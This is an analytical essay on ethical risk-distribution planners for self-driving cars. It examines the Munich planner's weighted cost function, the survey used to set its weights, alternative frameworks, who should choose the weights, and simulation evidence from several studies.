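J_risk(u) = w_B · [J_B(u) − J_R(u)/n] + w_M · J_M(u) + w_E · J_E(u)

J_B is the average risk, J_E is the average gap between people's risks, J_M is the worst possible harm raised to the power γ, and J_R is the sum of each person's risk multiplied by their responsibility. The weights w_B, w_E and w_M add up to 1. The December preprint by Geisslinger and colleagues misprints J_R as J_B, so in its formula J_B cancels out, leaving only the equality and maximin terms, J_E and J_M.

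Geisslinger combines the rules because each one alone leads to some choices that many people would reject. In one of his examples, a planner can expose one person to a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1, and keep another safe, or expose both to a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The total risks are 0.5 and 0.6, so a planner that only minimised total risk would put all of it on one person. Equality and maximin both favour sharing the risk, and in a weighted sum they can outweigh the small difference in the totals.

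### Scoring the three trajectories

The three-trajectory example shows what the sum does with a less tidy choice. The scores below leave out responsibility and give each of the other rules a weight of 1. (Weights of one third would divide every score by three and leave the order unchanged.)

| Trajectory | Average risk | Average gap | Worst harm | Score with power 1 | Score with power 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
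| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0018 | 0.50 | 0.5029 | 0.0039 |
| 2 | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.5025 | 0.0035 |
| 3 | 0.0016 | 0.0028 | 0.30 | 0.3044 | 0.0044 |

With a power of 1, the harm term outweighs the others. The worst harms differ by 0.20, while the average risk and the average gap together never exceed 0.0044, so the planner chooses trajectory 3 however the risks vary.

With a power of 10, the harm term shrinks to about 0.001 or less, and the planner chooses trajectory 2. But trajectory 2 is worse than trajectory 1 for both people, and its worst possible harm is no lower. The planner chooses it because its average risk is only 0.0014 higher, while its gap is 0.0018 smaller. With equal weights, the planner can't choose trajectory 1 at any power.

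The example shows that when equality is added to a sum, the other rules may not outweigh it where it favours something absurd. As the section on equality explained, once w_E is more than half of w_B, the sum can favour endangering the safest person for nobody's benefit.

That threshold depends on how the designer calculates the two costs. The model in *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* also adds weighted terms for total risk and inequality, but it doesn't divide them by the number of people or pairs. Raising the safest person's risk by d therefore adds d to the total and subtracts (n − 1)d from the inequality. With four people, as in that model's worked example, levelling down becomes possible once the equality weight exceeds a third of the total-risk weight. With eleven people, a tenth is enough. In the same example, one trajectory has a total risk of 0.31 and an inequality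 of 0.85, while another has 0.32 and 0.66. The second has the lower weighted sum unless the equality weight is less than about a twentieth of the total-risk weight. (A third trajectory has lower total risk and inequality than either, so this comparison doesn't affect the final choice.) A weighting such as "20% for equality" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

### Removing dominated trajectories

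The safeguard suggested for the equality rule would discard trajectory 2 before scoring because trajectory 1 dominates it, that is, trajectory 1 is better for someone and worse for nobody. If the planner applies only the equality rule, comparing people's risks is enough for this test, but with the full cost function the test has to compare more than those risks.

If the test compares only risk, trajectory 1 also dominates trajectory 3. But the cyclist's crash would be milder on trajectory 3, which is the only reason the maximin rule selects it. If the designers think that severity matters at all, the test should compare each person's harm as well as their risk. The test then removes trajectory 2 and keeps trajectory 3, and with the power set to 10, the planner chooses trajectory 1.

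The comparison also has to include travel time and comfort. Overtaking a cyclist is often riskier for everyone than staying behind, so a test based only on safety would forbid overtaking whenever the car could wait. The planner should discard a trajectory only if an alternative is also no slower and no less comfortable. It should also ignore differences below a tiny threshold, because on a busy street a trajectory that is much worse for two people will often be better by one part in a billion for somebody a hundred metres away.

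Comparing the candidates in pairs adds little work. A hundred candidates make 4,950 pairs, and the planner has already calculated the figures to compare. When Geisslinger measured the running time of his prototype, most of the added computation went into estimating risks and only about 0.1% into the ethical cost term.

The choice of weights matters just as much with the test. Suppose a fourth trajectory gave the cyclist and the occupant a risk of 0.0019 each and left their possible injuries unchanged. Compared with trajectory 1, the cyclist's risk would be 0.0001 lower and the occupant's 0.0017 higher. No other trajectory dominates this one, and with equal weights and a power of 10 it would beat all the others. There is real moral disagreement about whether such an exchange is fair, and the choice of weights has to settle it.

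### Principles out of context

In a 2023 commentary on the Munich planner, the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo objected that it takes ethical principles out of their context and that the principles can conflict. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) report a similar criticism that, when planners combine several ethical considerations in one cost function, it is unclear how the designers selected the principles, how the planners resolve conflicts between them, and how the resulting decisions fit legal and social expectations.

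The complaint about context is largely right. Rawls meant maximin for the basic structure of society, and Kauppinen's account of liability depends on what people knew and could have done, which the planner can't observe. None of these theories recommends the sum, either. A utilitarian would give no weight to gaps between people, and Rawls would not let any gain for the better-off, however large, outweigh a loss to the worst-off. Including a term for each theory therefore doesn't justify the sum, and people have to judge it by the choices it produces.

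Conflict between the principles is less damaging, because a planner would hardly need several if they always agreed. Moral pluralists accept several basic principles without ranking them, but they usually leave the balance to judgement in each case. The Munich planner uses the same relative weights on every street and at every speed.

Geisslinger's dissertation, which he submitted in October 2023, contains an answer to objections of this kind. He contrasts philosophers, who look for ultimate and internally consistent solutions, with engineers, who try to improve on what exists, and he presents the planner as a first suggestion. He also explains how he selected the principles. From the literature he collected ten that could apply to sharing out risk, and he left several out:

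| Principle | Why Geisslinger left it out |
|---|---|
| Egoism and altruism | Both need to know which person is in the ego vehicle, which conflicts with choosing fairly behind a veil of ignorance |
| Randomness | The car would sometimes take a trajectory that looked worse, which would be hard to justify |
| Giving later risks less weight | It adds another parameter and doesn't guide how people share the risk |

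Geisslinger included consent only in part, through a survey about the principles, and concedes that selecting principles from the literature can't guarantee a complete list. The case against randomness also rules out lotteries such as Kauppinen's, which has a four-in-five chance of endangering Jerry.

This explains where the terms come from, and the modesty is reasonable for a first version, but it leaves open how much one rule should give way to another. That depends on the weights, which somebody has to supply, so the defence of the whole planner depends on where the weights come from.

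### Ranking the rules instead

A planner that ranks its objectives needs no weights. In 2020, Wang and colleagues built a controller of this kind for autonomous vehicles using lexicographic optimisation. It compares options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. The Munich planner's validity levels are also a strict ranking.

Ranking the rules is easy to explain to the public, but in the three-trajectory example the top-ranked rule almost entirely determines the choice. If total risk ranks first, the planner chooses trajectory 1 without applying equality or maximin, because no two trajectories have the same average risk. It chooses trajectory 2 if equality ranks first and trajectory 3 if maximin does.

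A designer can give the lower rules some influence by keeping every trajectory that comes close to the best on the top rule. Suppose total risk ranks highest and the planner keeps any trajectory whose average risk is within 0.0006 of the lowest. This leaves trajectories 1 and 3 and eliminates trajectory 2. The planner then chooses trajectory 1 if equality is the next rule, or trajectory 3 if maximin is.

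The margin is still a trade-off. With two people present, it allows up to 0.0012 extra expected serious injuries per choice, or up to 1,200 over a million such choices. But a community can discuss that figure more easily than a weight of 0.35 on the tenth power of a harm. The margin also caps how much total risk can rise for the sake of the lower rules, which a weighted sum doesn't do.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), which deals with machines in general, limits the resources a planner may use on acting ethically before it reaches its goal. Among the plans that count as moral within this limit, the planner chooses the one that uses the least. Without a limit, an ethical plan might never reach the goal, like a person who donates to charity until she is bankrupt. For a car, the limit could be on delay, which would reverse the Munich arrangement of limiting risk but not delay. A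 car behind a slow cyclist would then have to rule out any plan that kept it waiting too long on average, even if every faster plan put the cyclist in more danger. That is hard to defend, because the cyclist would bear the added danger to save the passengers time.

### Scoring trajectories by people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, start from the people a trajectory affects and ask how well it fits their reasons. They draw on the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system's behaviour to respond to the reasons of the relevant people. Their score for a trajectory T is

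S(T) = B(w) · [w₁S₁(T) + w₂S₂(T) + …]

Each S measures, from 0 to 1, how well the trajectory suits one person or institution. Each w is that party's weight, and B(w) is a penalty for unequal weights. The paper presents the score as a check on an existing planner's output, so it is meant to be used alongside risk estimates.

The test case comes from a real drive in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal, while a human driver ahead overtook. In the simulated version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants the car to keep its distance and not follow her for long. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

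With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Suryana and colleagues conclude that a close overtake suits the three parties' reasons better than waiting, though they add that the ranking changes a lot with the weights.

The formulas may explain why the small gap did so well. If distances are in metres and times in seconds, a car that is one metre closer than the cyclist would like lowers her score at that moment by 18%, while one that follows her for five seconds too long lowers it by 63%. Each party's score is also averaged over the whole trajectory, so a close pass that lasts one second in ten affects only a tenth of it. A cyclist might well mind the close pass more than being followed, because being hit could kill her. The method includes neither the probability of a collision nor the harm it would cause, so it can't distinguish a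 tight but safe pass from a dangerous one.

The penalty B(w) is meant to stop designers from ignoring any party. It falls to zero if any party's weight is zero, and Suryana and colleagues report a value of 0.487 for weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, though their printed formula gives 0.404. But B(w) depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number. As long as it is above zero, it can't change which trajectory is chosen. If a designer gave the driver 98% of the weight, every trajectory would score lower, but the car would still drive for the driver's convenience.

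The framework makes explicit whose impatience counts and how much, a choice that the Munich formula leaves implicit in its terms for mobility and comfort. Like the Munich planner, it needs weights, but someone must also decide who gets a score. Here the driver and a policymaker together have two thirds of the weight, although the car is unlikely to injure either of them.

### The Ethical Vehicle Experiment

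Geisslinger took the weights for the Munich planner from an online survey, the TUM Ethical Vehicle Experiment. He advertised it on LinkedIn and in the journal article about the planner, and 273 people took part. He excluded anyone who had answered a question in under two seconds, which left 247 participants.

Each participant answered nine questions. Each question had two options, and each option gave two people a probability of harm and an amount of harm, from 0 for no injury to 1 for the greatest possible injury. The questions didn't mention cars or traffic, and participants judged as outside observers. Drawings of ten small figures showed each probability, with two figures coloured for a 20% chance of harm.

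In the sample question, option A gives one person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and leaves the other safe. Option B gives one person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the other a 20% chance of a harm of 1. The options compare like this:

| Cost | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gap between the two risks | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Worst harm | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The average risks are equal, so a participant's choice can only reflect the other two rules. Option A scores 0.4 higher on inequality, and option B scores 0.4 higher on worst harm. If her answers follow a weighted sum, choosing A means she gives maximin more weight than equality, and choosing B means the opposite.

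Every answer rules out some combinations of weights in this way. Geisslinger then searched the possible combinations in steps of 0.01 for the one that contradicted the nine answers least. Where several combinations fitted all nine answers, he took the centre of the area they covered.

On average, participants gave total risk a weight of 53.5%, maximin 34.7% and equality 11.7%. They agreed most about equality. Most rejected an option that was more equal but had both a higher total risk and a worse possible harm. They were divided when total risk conflicted with maximin, and individual weights for maximin ranged over about 85 percentage points.

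Geisslinger also found that a weighted sum could reproduce all nine answers for 80.6% of participants, compared with about 7% for someone answering at random. The fit was poor for 29 people, none of whom accepted an invitation to explain how they had decided.

Most participants answered consistently, which is a good result for an unpaid online survey but weaker evidence that the planner has the right principles. Someone who considered only total risk, or only the worst harm, would also fit the model perfectly. The questions also left out responsibility, travel time and who chose to take a risk, so participants couldn't show whether they cared about these factors.

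The sample is also a weakness, because about 80% of the participants were men, and most were German and in their twenties. Geisslinger says that the group is not representative and that his aim was to develop a method. He also calls the average a compromise rather than a consensus. If half the participants cared only about total risk and half only about maximin, the average would be a mixture that nobody chose. He suggests that future surveys ask whether people could accept a proposed setting, which might show more agreement than asking for their favourite.

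The weights would not fit the planner even if the sample were perfect, because the participants and the planner used different measures of harm. Participants saw a scale of injury, on which many would naturally read 1 as death. In the planner, harm is the probability of a serious or worse injury. A participant who accepted more total risk to avoid the worst injury was expressing a view about severity, but the planner applies her answer to that probability.

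The power γ causes a similar mismatch. The sample question's costs match Geisslinger's design only if the power is 1, but the planner needs a higher power to bring harm down to the scale of its tiny risks. At a power of 10, the worst harms in that question would be 0.006 and 1, a difference of 0.994 instead of 0.4, so the same answers would imply different weights.

In the three-trajectory example, the average weights prevent levelling down because the equality weight is only about a fifth of the total-risk weight. But the choice between the other two trajectories depends on the power, which participants were never told about. With a power of 10, trajectory 1 beats trajectory 3 by 0.00114 to 0.00119, and with a power of 9, trajectory 3 wins.

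The weights also fail to change the result in Geisslinger's example against using maximin alone, where two people face either certain collisions with harms of 0.6 and 0.5 or a 50% chance each of a harm of 1. He says the 50% chances may seem the intuitive choice to many people. With the survey's weights and a power of 1, the certain collisions are still chosen because they score lower (0.51 against 0.61), and a higher power widens the difference. The combined score would favour the 50% chances only if maximin's share of the weight fell from 35% to below about 13%.

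### Who should set the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights open so that cultures or even individuals can adapt them, though they say more research is needed on how far this is permissible. Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor had already proposed an "ethical knob" that would let passengers set their car to favour other people, favour themselves or treat everyone impartially.

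Leaving the choice to owners respects their different moral views and would let those who want to protect others do so. But the cyclist is subject to settings she didn't choose and can't see. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that many buyers would choose settings that favour their own safety.

Owners would still be tempted to favour themselves if the selfish setting were removed. None of the Munich rules singles out the car's occupants, but Geisslinger's results for the separate rules suggest that an owner could protect himself at the expense of vulnerable road users by setting the weight on equality to zero, and he could describe this as minimising overall risk.

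Thresholds could limit what owners may choose. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* describes two "moral profiles" for dilemmas, in which each road user is scored on the strength of her claim to protection. Under "threshold egoism", the car minimises the expected harm to itself until the risk to someone with a stronger claim becomes severe. Under "risk averse altruism", it protects the road user with the strongest claim until its own collision becomes severe. Even a car using threshold egoism therefore has to spare people with stronger claims from severe danger. But it may still shift risk onto them below the threshold, where most of the risk in ordinary driving lies.

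If nobody else chooses the weights, manufacturers will. They already have to choose the power, the forecasting method and the minimum collision probability, and they know better than anyone how these interact. Geisslinger expects that different manufacturers might offer different ethical settings. Competition over these settings would favour car buyers over pedestrians, who can't choose which brand of car they encounter when crossing the road.

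*Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Paulo and Kirchmair, 2025) argues for giving the public a say through regulation that takes account of both public morality and moral theory, within the bounds of human rights. According to *Enter Technico* (Hölzer, 2025), the book stages a debate between two invented professors. Principia reasons from law and duty and thinks that surveys of laypeople trivialise the moral questions. Skeptico agrees that survey results shouldn't become policy without reflection but denies that they are worthless.

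Other researchers take similar positions. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* defends a role in regulation for studies such as the Moral Machine, a very large online survey about whom a car should spare in a crash. *Goodness behind a wheel* cites several scholars who favour a "hybrid" method that combines laypeople's intuitions with expert judgement.

Hölzer broadly accepts the argument but thinks the debate lacks an engineer. He adds one, Technico, who asks whether a car could carry out what the professors propose. According to the book, regulation has to "talk to code", and Hölzer complains that it only hints at how. The Munich weights show how much detail that would take. A law that set the weight for equality at 12% would have almost no definite effect unless it also fixed the formula for inequality, the harm scale and the power.

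Technico proposes that a car facing a crash should brake by default and not swerve. Regulators would then not have to decide whom a swerving car should hit. Ordinary traffic would still need weights, because the braking rule doesn't tell a car where to drive between a truck and a cyclist. Hölzer himself warns that a system that minimises the number of crashes could shift danger from car occupants to vulnerable road users.

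The public is better placed than owners or manufacturers to choose the weights, because everyone on the road bears the consequences. But most people can't judge a weight directly. Regulators could instead show a representative sample of people, including those who never ride in autonomous cars, how cars with different candidate settings behave in the same traffic and how many injuries each group of road users could expect. They could then ask which settings people would accept. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* takes a similar approach. It builds a scoring function from people's choices and describes plans to test whether the wider public finds the resulting decisions acceptable, and to revise the function with legal oversight and experience from the road.

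Engineers would still have to exclude settings that no informed person could want, such as those that let the planner choose a dominated trajectory. A vote among the remaining settings could go against cyclists because drivers outnumber them, so the vote that sets the weights should not also set the maximum acceptable risk. The maximum protects each person separately, and cyclists would have little protection if a majority could raise it for its own convenience.

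## What simulation tests show

Before regulators could tell people how many injuries each setting would cause, somebody would have to measure it. The main measurements come from simulation.

### The Munich test

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad. The Munich planner weighted its total-risk, equality and maximin rules equally. A selfish planner considered only the ego vehicle's risk, and a standard planner left risk out of its cost function. In each scenario, the car starts at a given position and speed and must reach a goal. The other road users follow fixed paths, which researchers either recorded in real traffic or designed by hand.

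Many of the hand-designed scenarios are deliberately difficult. In one, the car has to turn left through a gap between two oncoming vehicles because the vehicle behind will hit it if it waits. Geisslinger notes that the winning entries in a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved only 36% of the scenarios in one phase and 50% in the other. Crashes are therefore much more common than in ordinary traffic, which helps in comparing planners but means the totals don't predict injuries on real roads.

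The driving task was also simpler than real driving. The planners scored trajectories only on risk, distance from the planned route and difference from the target speed. The score left out comfort, and the simulated car followed each chosen trajectory exactly.

The team first compared the 100 highest risks that each planner calculated for the ego vehicle, for all other road users, and for vulnerable road users alone. They used the highest values because nearly all the others were close to zero under every planner. The standard planner had the highest risks for every group. The Munich and selfish planners had similar risks for the ego vehicle, but the Munich planner had clearly lower risks for other road users, especially vulnerable ones.

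Geisslinger later repeated the test with the weights from his survey and found the same pattern. The average risk to the ego vehicle was 3.42 × 10⁻⁵ under the Munich planner and 2.29 × 10⁻⁵ under the selfish one. The Munich planner raised the occupants' average risk by about 50%, though the increase was tiny in absolute terms.

He also added up the harm from the crashes that happened in the simulation. The table uses his figures for the survey weights. Its separate figure for people in other vehicles is the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

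| Harm to | Standard planner | Selfish planner | Munich planner | Total-risk rule alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle's occupants | 12.30 | 8.97 | 9.48 | 9.32 |
| People in other vehicles | 8.63 | 3.16 | 4.23 | 4.00 |
| Vulnerable road users | 7.75 | 3.41 | 1.50 | 1.58 |
| Total | 28.68 | 15.54 | 15.21 | 14.90 |

The Munich planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91, or 56%, compared with the selfish planner. Harm rose by 0.51 for the car's occupants and by 1.07 for people in other vehicles. About two thirds of the added harm fell on people in other vehicles, although Geisslinger describes the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the ego vehicle. The exchange may still be fair, because people in other vehicles have a vehicle body to protect them. But they did not choose to ride in an autonomous car, so the argument that its passengers should accept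 more risk for the sake of a cyclist does not apply to them.

Because these changes largely cancel out, total harm was only 2% lower than under the selfish planner. In the earlier test with equal weights, harm to all road users outside the car was similar under the two planners, although the calculated risks had differed clearly. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this mismatch to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

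Most of the safety gain came from considering risk at all. Compared with the standard planner, the selfish planner caused 13.14 less harm and the Munich planner 13.47 less. A selfish planner also protects other people to some extent, because a car that avoids a truck to protect its own occupants also protects the truck driver.

This protection should be much weaker for pedestrians, because hitting one barely injures the car's occupants. But the Munich harm formula overstates the danger to occupants in such a crash, so the selfish planner's calculations artificially favored avoiding pedestrians. With a more accurate formula, a selfish planner might put pedestrians at considerably more risk than it did in this test.

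### Which rules make a difference

The total-risk rule did almost as well on its own as the full Munich planner. It caused slightly less harm overall, and slightly less to both the car's occupants and people in other vehicles. Compared with the selfish planner, it reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.83, slightly less than the Munich planner's reduction of 1.91. The simulations therefore support counting everyone's risk, but they don't show that adding the equality and maximin rules improves the result.

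This is surprising, because those two rules together had almost half the weight and gave quite different results when Geisslinger ran each alone. The exponent γ may have made the maximin cost too small to matter in many situations, and the equality rule had little weight.

Geisslinger also checked whether the rules duplicate one another by calculating each rule's cost for the planner's trajectories and measuring how strongly the costs correlated within each scenario. The total-risk, equality and selfish costs were highly correlated. This is expected because a trajectory that brings the car close to another vehicle raises the risk to both parties, and usually the difference between their risks as well.

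He then used a linear formula to predict each of the three Munich costs from the other two. For total risk and equality, the correlation between predicted and actual costs was 0.43, so each prediction accounts for about 19% of the variation. For maximin, the correlation was 0.06, which accounts for less than 1%. Equality and total risk overlap, but neither can replace the other, and maximin is almost independent of both. Maximin differs from the other rules because it ignores collision probability, so its independence is not in itself a merit.

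The correlation describes all the trajectories that Geisslinger compared, but the planner selects only the one with the lowest cost. Even if high total risk and a large gap in risk go together on most trajectories, the trajectory with the lowest total risk may not have the smallest gap, so the two rules can still lead to different choices.

Geisslinger compared the rules more directly by taking the best trajectory under each rule and measuring how far apart the car's positions would be after two seconds. The rules often agreed closely, but in some scenarios the average distance was more than 15 metres for every pair of rules. That is much wider than a lane, so the trajectories must have differed mainly in speed. A gap of 15 metres after two seconds means a difference in average speed of 7.5 m/s, or 27 km/h. Maximin differed most from the other two rules, which fits its strong dependence on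 speed.

Geisslinger found that selfish and ethical planners produced trajectories that looked nearly the same in most scenarios, and that the differences in harm became visible only over many scenarios. A regulator who watched a few demonstration drives would therefore learn very little about how a car distributes risk.

### How far to trust the results

Geisslinger and colleagues used fixed paths so that every planner faced the same traffic, but this means other road users never brake, swerve or step back. This probably makes planners that slow down for others score worse, and it may exaggerate how much the Munich planner harms people in vehicles by protecting vulnerable road users. On the other hand, pedestrians in the simulation can't jump clear of a selfish planner's car, as some could on a real street.

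The fixed paths are also why the team left out the responsibility discount. Only the car can react, so only the car can avoid a collision, no matter who is breaking the rules. The results therefore give no evidence about the discount's effects.

The totals depend on few crashes. Each person's harm in a crash is at most 1, so two very severe crashes could account for the 1.91 drop in harm to vulnerable road users, and one could account for the whole increase in harm to the car's occupants. Geisslinger gives no margin of error for the totals. The percentages are therefore far too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

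Another group's results are also a reason for caution. In Wei and Wang's experiment, the unmodified Munich planner caused a total harm of 22.35, compared with 15.21 in Geisslinger's test. Different weights or scenarios could explain the difference, but it is more than twenty times the gap between Geisslinger's selfish and Munich planners.

The measures of success also depend partly on the planners. The comparison of the 100 highest risks uses the same forecasts and harm formula that the Munich planner uses to choose trajectories. If the forecasts missed a common danger, the planner would not account for it and the score would not reflect the mistake. Accumulated harm is a better measure because the simulation determines whether two road users collide, although how much each collision counts still depends on the planner's harm formula.

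The ego vehicle had the lowest calculated risks of any group, but its occupants suffered the most harm. According to Geisslinger, this is mainly because the ego vehicle can hit fixed objects and the edge of the road, while the other road users stay on their set paths. Some of the occupants' harm therefore came from crashes that injured nobody else, so comparing it with other people's harm does not show whether the planner shared risk fairly.

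The test also doesn't separate how cautious a planner is from whom it protects. All the planners gave the risk cost the same weight relative to speed, but the selfish planner's risk cost is the ego vehicle's own risk, while the total-risk planner's is an average over everyone. The same weight can therefore make one planner drive more slowly than another, so some of the difference in harm may come from speed rather than from how the planners distribute risk.

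### A policy trained to limit risk

Li and Okhrin used similar costs in a different kind of planner. They used reinforcement learning to train a policy, which maps situations to actions. The software drives in a simulator, receives a reward for good results and gradually changes its policy to increase its reward. The figures here come from *Learning to Drive Ethically*, the earlier version of the study, which Li and Okhrin (2025) later revised as *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*.

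The EthicAR agent chooses the car's target position across the road, its target speed and the time to reach them, up to two seconds. Conventional control software then calculates a smooth path and follows it. The agent earns points for making progress and staying near a desired speed, and loses points for jerk. It gets 25 points for reaching its destination, and loses 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for leaving the road or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

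Risk enters as a constraint on what the agent may do to earn this reward:

maximise J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η

Here π is the policy, J is the total reward it can expect, D is the total risk cost it can expect, and η is the limit on that cost. Both totals cover the whole drive and give later moments less weight. The training software enforces the limit by maximising

J(π) − λ[D(π) − η]

It raises the penalty factor λ when the policy exceeds the limit η and lowers it when the policy is within the limit. Designers therefore don't have to fix in advance how much speed is worth a given amount of risk, but they must choose η. Li and Okhrin tried values of 0.6, 0.75 and 1.0.

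In the ethical mode, the risk cost is the sum of the Munich planner's total-risk, equality and maximin terms, each multiplied by 3.33. In the selfish mode, it is ten times the average risk that other road users pose to the ego vehicle. Neither mode includes a responsibility term.

Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so the risk cost is nearly always close to zero and gives the agent little to learn from. Li and Okhrin's software therefore stores past moments and more often replays those in which the agent's estimate of future reward or cost was furthest from what happened. The agent also has a memory of earlier moments, which helps it estimate where nearby vehicles are heading.

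Li and Okhrin trained the agents in the MetaDrive simulator on 1,300 scenarios from the Waymo Open Dataset, which contains recordings from six US cities. They then tested them on 75 scenarios that the agents had not seen. For comparison, they trained one version without the selective replay, one without the memory, and one that subtracted the risk cost from the reward instead of limiting it. A standard agent had no risk cost at all. The average risks for EthicAR and the standard agent were:

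| Agent | Cost limit | Risk to the ego vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| EthicAR, selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| EthicAR, ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |

As in the Munich test, considering risk at all made the largest difference. With a limit of 0.6, the selfish agent reduced the risk to others by 75% and the ethical agent by 82%, both compared with the standard agent. The ethical agent put others at less risk than the selfish one at all three limits.

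Li and Okhrin say the selfish agent benefits others because road users interact, so smoother and safer driving also reduces the danger to people nearby. The reward could also explain the benefit, since in every mode the agent loses more points for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist than for hitting a vehicle. Because this part of its training protects vulnerable road users, the selfish agent isn't selfish in the sense of the Munich test.

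The evidence that ethical driving also protects the car's own occupants is weak. Li and Okhrin conclude that cooperation makes the ego vehicle safer, which would remove much of the conflict between buyers and other road users. The ethical agent's own risk was lower than the selfish agent's at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but higher at 1.0. The selfish agent's own risk was also higher under the two stricter limits than under the loosest one, although stricter limits should lower it. Differences of this size may therefore come from chance in the training.

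The same limit also restricts the two modes differently. Suppose the ego vehicle's risk is 0.04 and the only other road user's risk is 0.10. The selfish cost is 10 × 0.04 = 0.40. In the ethical mode, the average risk is 0.07 and the gap between the two risks is 0.06, so these two terms add up to 3.33 × 0.13, or about 0.43, and the maximin term adds more. The same drive has a higher cost in the ethical mode, so the ethical agent has to drive more cautiously to stay within the limit. That caution would protect the car's occupants too, even if cooperation had no benefit of its own. Once the selfish agent is within its limit, the constraint does not require it to reduce its risk further.

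The ethical costs didn't reliably help the simpler agents. Without the memory, the ethical mode put others at more risk than the selfish mode at all three limits, and without the selective replay, it did so at two of the three. Li and Okhrin attribute such results to ineffective training, which is plausible because these agents also failed to keep their costs within the limit during training. With a learned policy, a designer can specify a cost that counts everyone's risk and still get a car that endangers others more, because training may not produce the intended behavior. A planner that scores every candidate trajectory with an explicit formula avoids this problem.

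### Behaviour and travel

Li and Okhrin also looked for moments of acute danger, when the car was less than two seconds from a collision with another vehicle and the risk to others was above 0.25. The standard agent had the most, and the ethical agent had only three, all isolated.

One example scenario closely resembles the case of the truck and the cyclist. The car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road, and the oncoming lane is full of traffic. The standard agent tries to overtake and leaves the cyclist an uncomfortably small gap. The versions without memory or selective replay make similar attempts. EthicAR stays behind the cyclist, and the risk to others remains at about 0.1 until the scenario ends.

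In another scenario, the autonomous car is driving beside a cyclist and has priority when a second car turns right into its road. The standard agent and the version without selective replay keep up their speed and crash into the turning car within six seconds. EthicAR moves slightly to the left to give the cyclist more room, then yields to the turning car. These examples show how the training can make a car drive, but Li and Okhrin selected them and don't report how many crashes each agent had across all 75 scenarios.

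Li and Okhrin don't report journey times, so it is unclear how much this caution slowed the vehicle. They do report acceleration and jerk, which stayed within tolerable ranges for passengers, though the selfish EthicAR agent gave a slightly less comfortable ride than the others. During training with a limit of 1.0, all the agents earned similar rewards. Since the reward includes speed and progress, the ethical agent was probably not much slower at that limit. The limit of 0.6 reduced risk most and would be the most likely to cause delays.

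The Waymo recordings make the test traffic more realistic than hand-designed scenarios, but not fully interactive. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, because the risk model relies on those paths. As in the Munich test, the study measures success mainly by the same kind of risk that the agents learned to limit.

### A stronger test

The simulations by Tolksdorf and colleagues, in which the other vehicles don't react either, also found that a car could reduce other people's risk while only slightly increasing the risk to its own occupants. Three studies with different planners have therefore found an effect in the same direction. They are weaker evidence of its size, because all three simulate traffic that doesn't react and use risk estimates related to those the planners use.

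A better test would start with road users who respond to the car. Simulated drivers would brake for a slower vehicle, and pedestrians would hesitate, step back or change direction. No single model of human behaviour is accurate enough to rely on alone, so the researchers should repeat the test with several models and check whether the planners rank in the same order each time. They could then switch on the responsibility discount and include children, people avoiding an obstruction and people who simply break the rules.

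To separate caution from fairness, the researchers should adjust each planner until all of them complete the same share of journeys in the same average time, then compare who gets hurt. If the Munich planner still injured fewer vulnerable road users than the selfish one, slower driving could not be the reason. They should also test a planner that uses only the total-risk rule, because the equality and maximin rules are beneficial only if adding them improves on that planner's results.

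Researchers should score the planners with a harm model that none of them optimises, preferably one that includes vehicle height. They should also publish the number and severity of crashes for each group and say who else was involved. Since every planner drives the same scenarios, researchers can count how often one planner did better or worse than another for a given group. This would show whether a difference in total harm comes from a general tendency or from a few severe crashes.

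Some of this work would require fairly few resources. TUMFTM's repository contains the settings for the ethical, selfish and standard planners and specifies the exact version of the scenarios. Running one planner through all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours with ten parallel processes and a graphics processor. The software logs each run, so researchers could make the comparison scenario by scenario without building a new simulator.

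Geisslinger suggests collecting the scenarios in which the rules, including the selfish one, produce clearly different trajectories. Testing on these scenarios would show a planner's priorities but exaggerate how much the ethical settings matter in everyday driving. Researchers would therefore also need a sample of ordinary traffic, with each situation about as common as it is on the road, to estimate how many people those priorities are likely to affect.

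In a real vehicle, the planner would also have to finish its calculations on time, whereas a simulation can be paused until they are done. Geisslinger's prototype ran on a single core of a laptop processor. For 100 candidate trajectories and five other road users, his measurements add up to about 380 milliseconds per planning cycle, but a planner that runs ten times a second has only 100 milliseconds. He expects that running the calculations in parallel and rewriting the code in a faster language would solve this.

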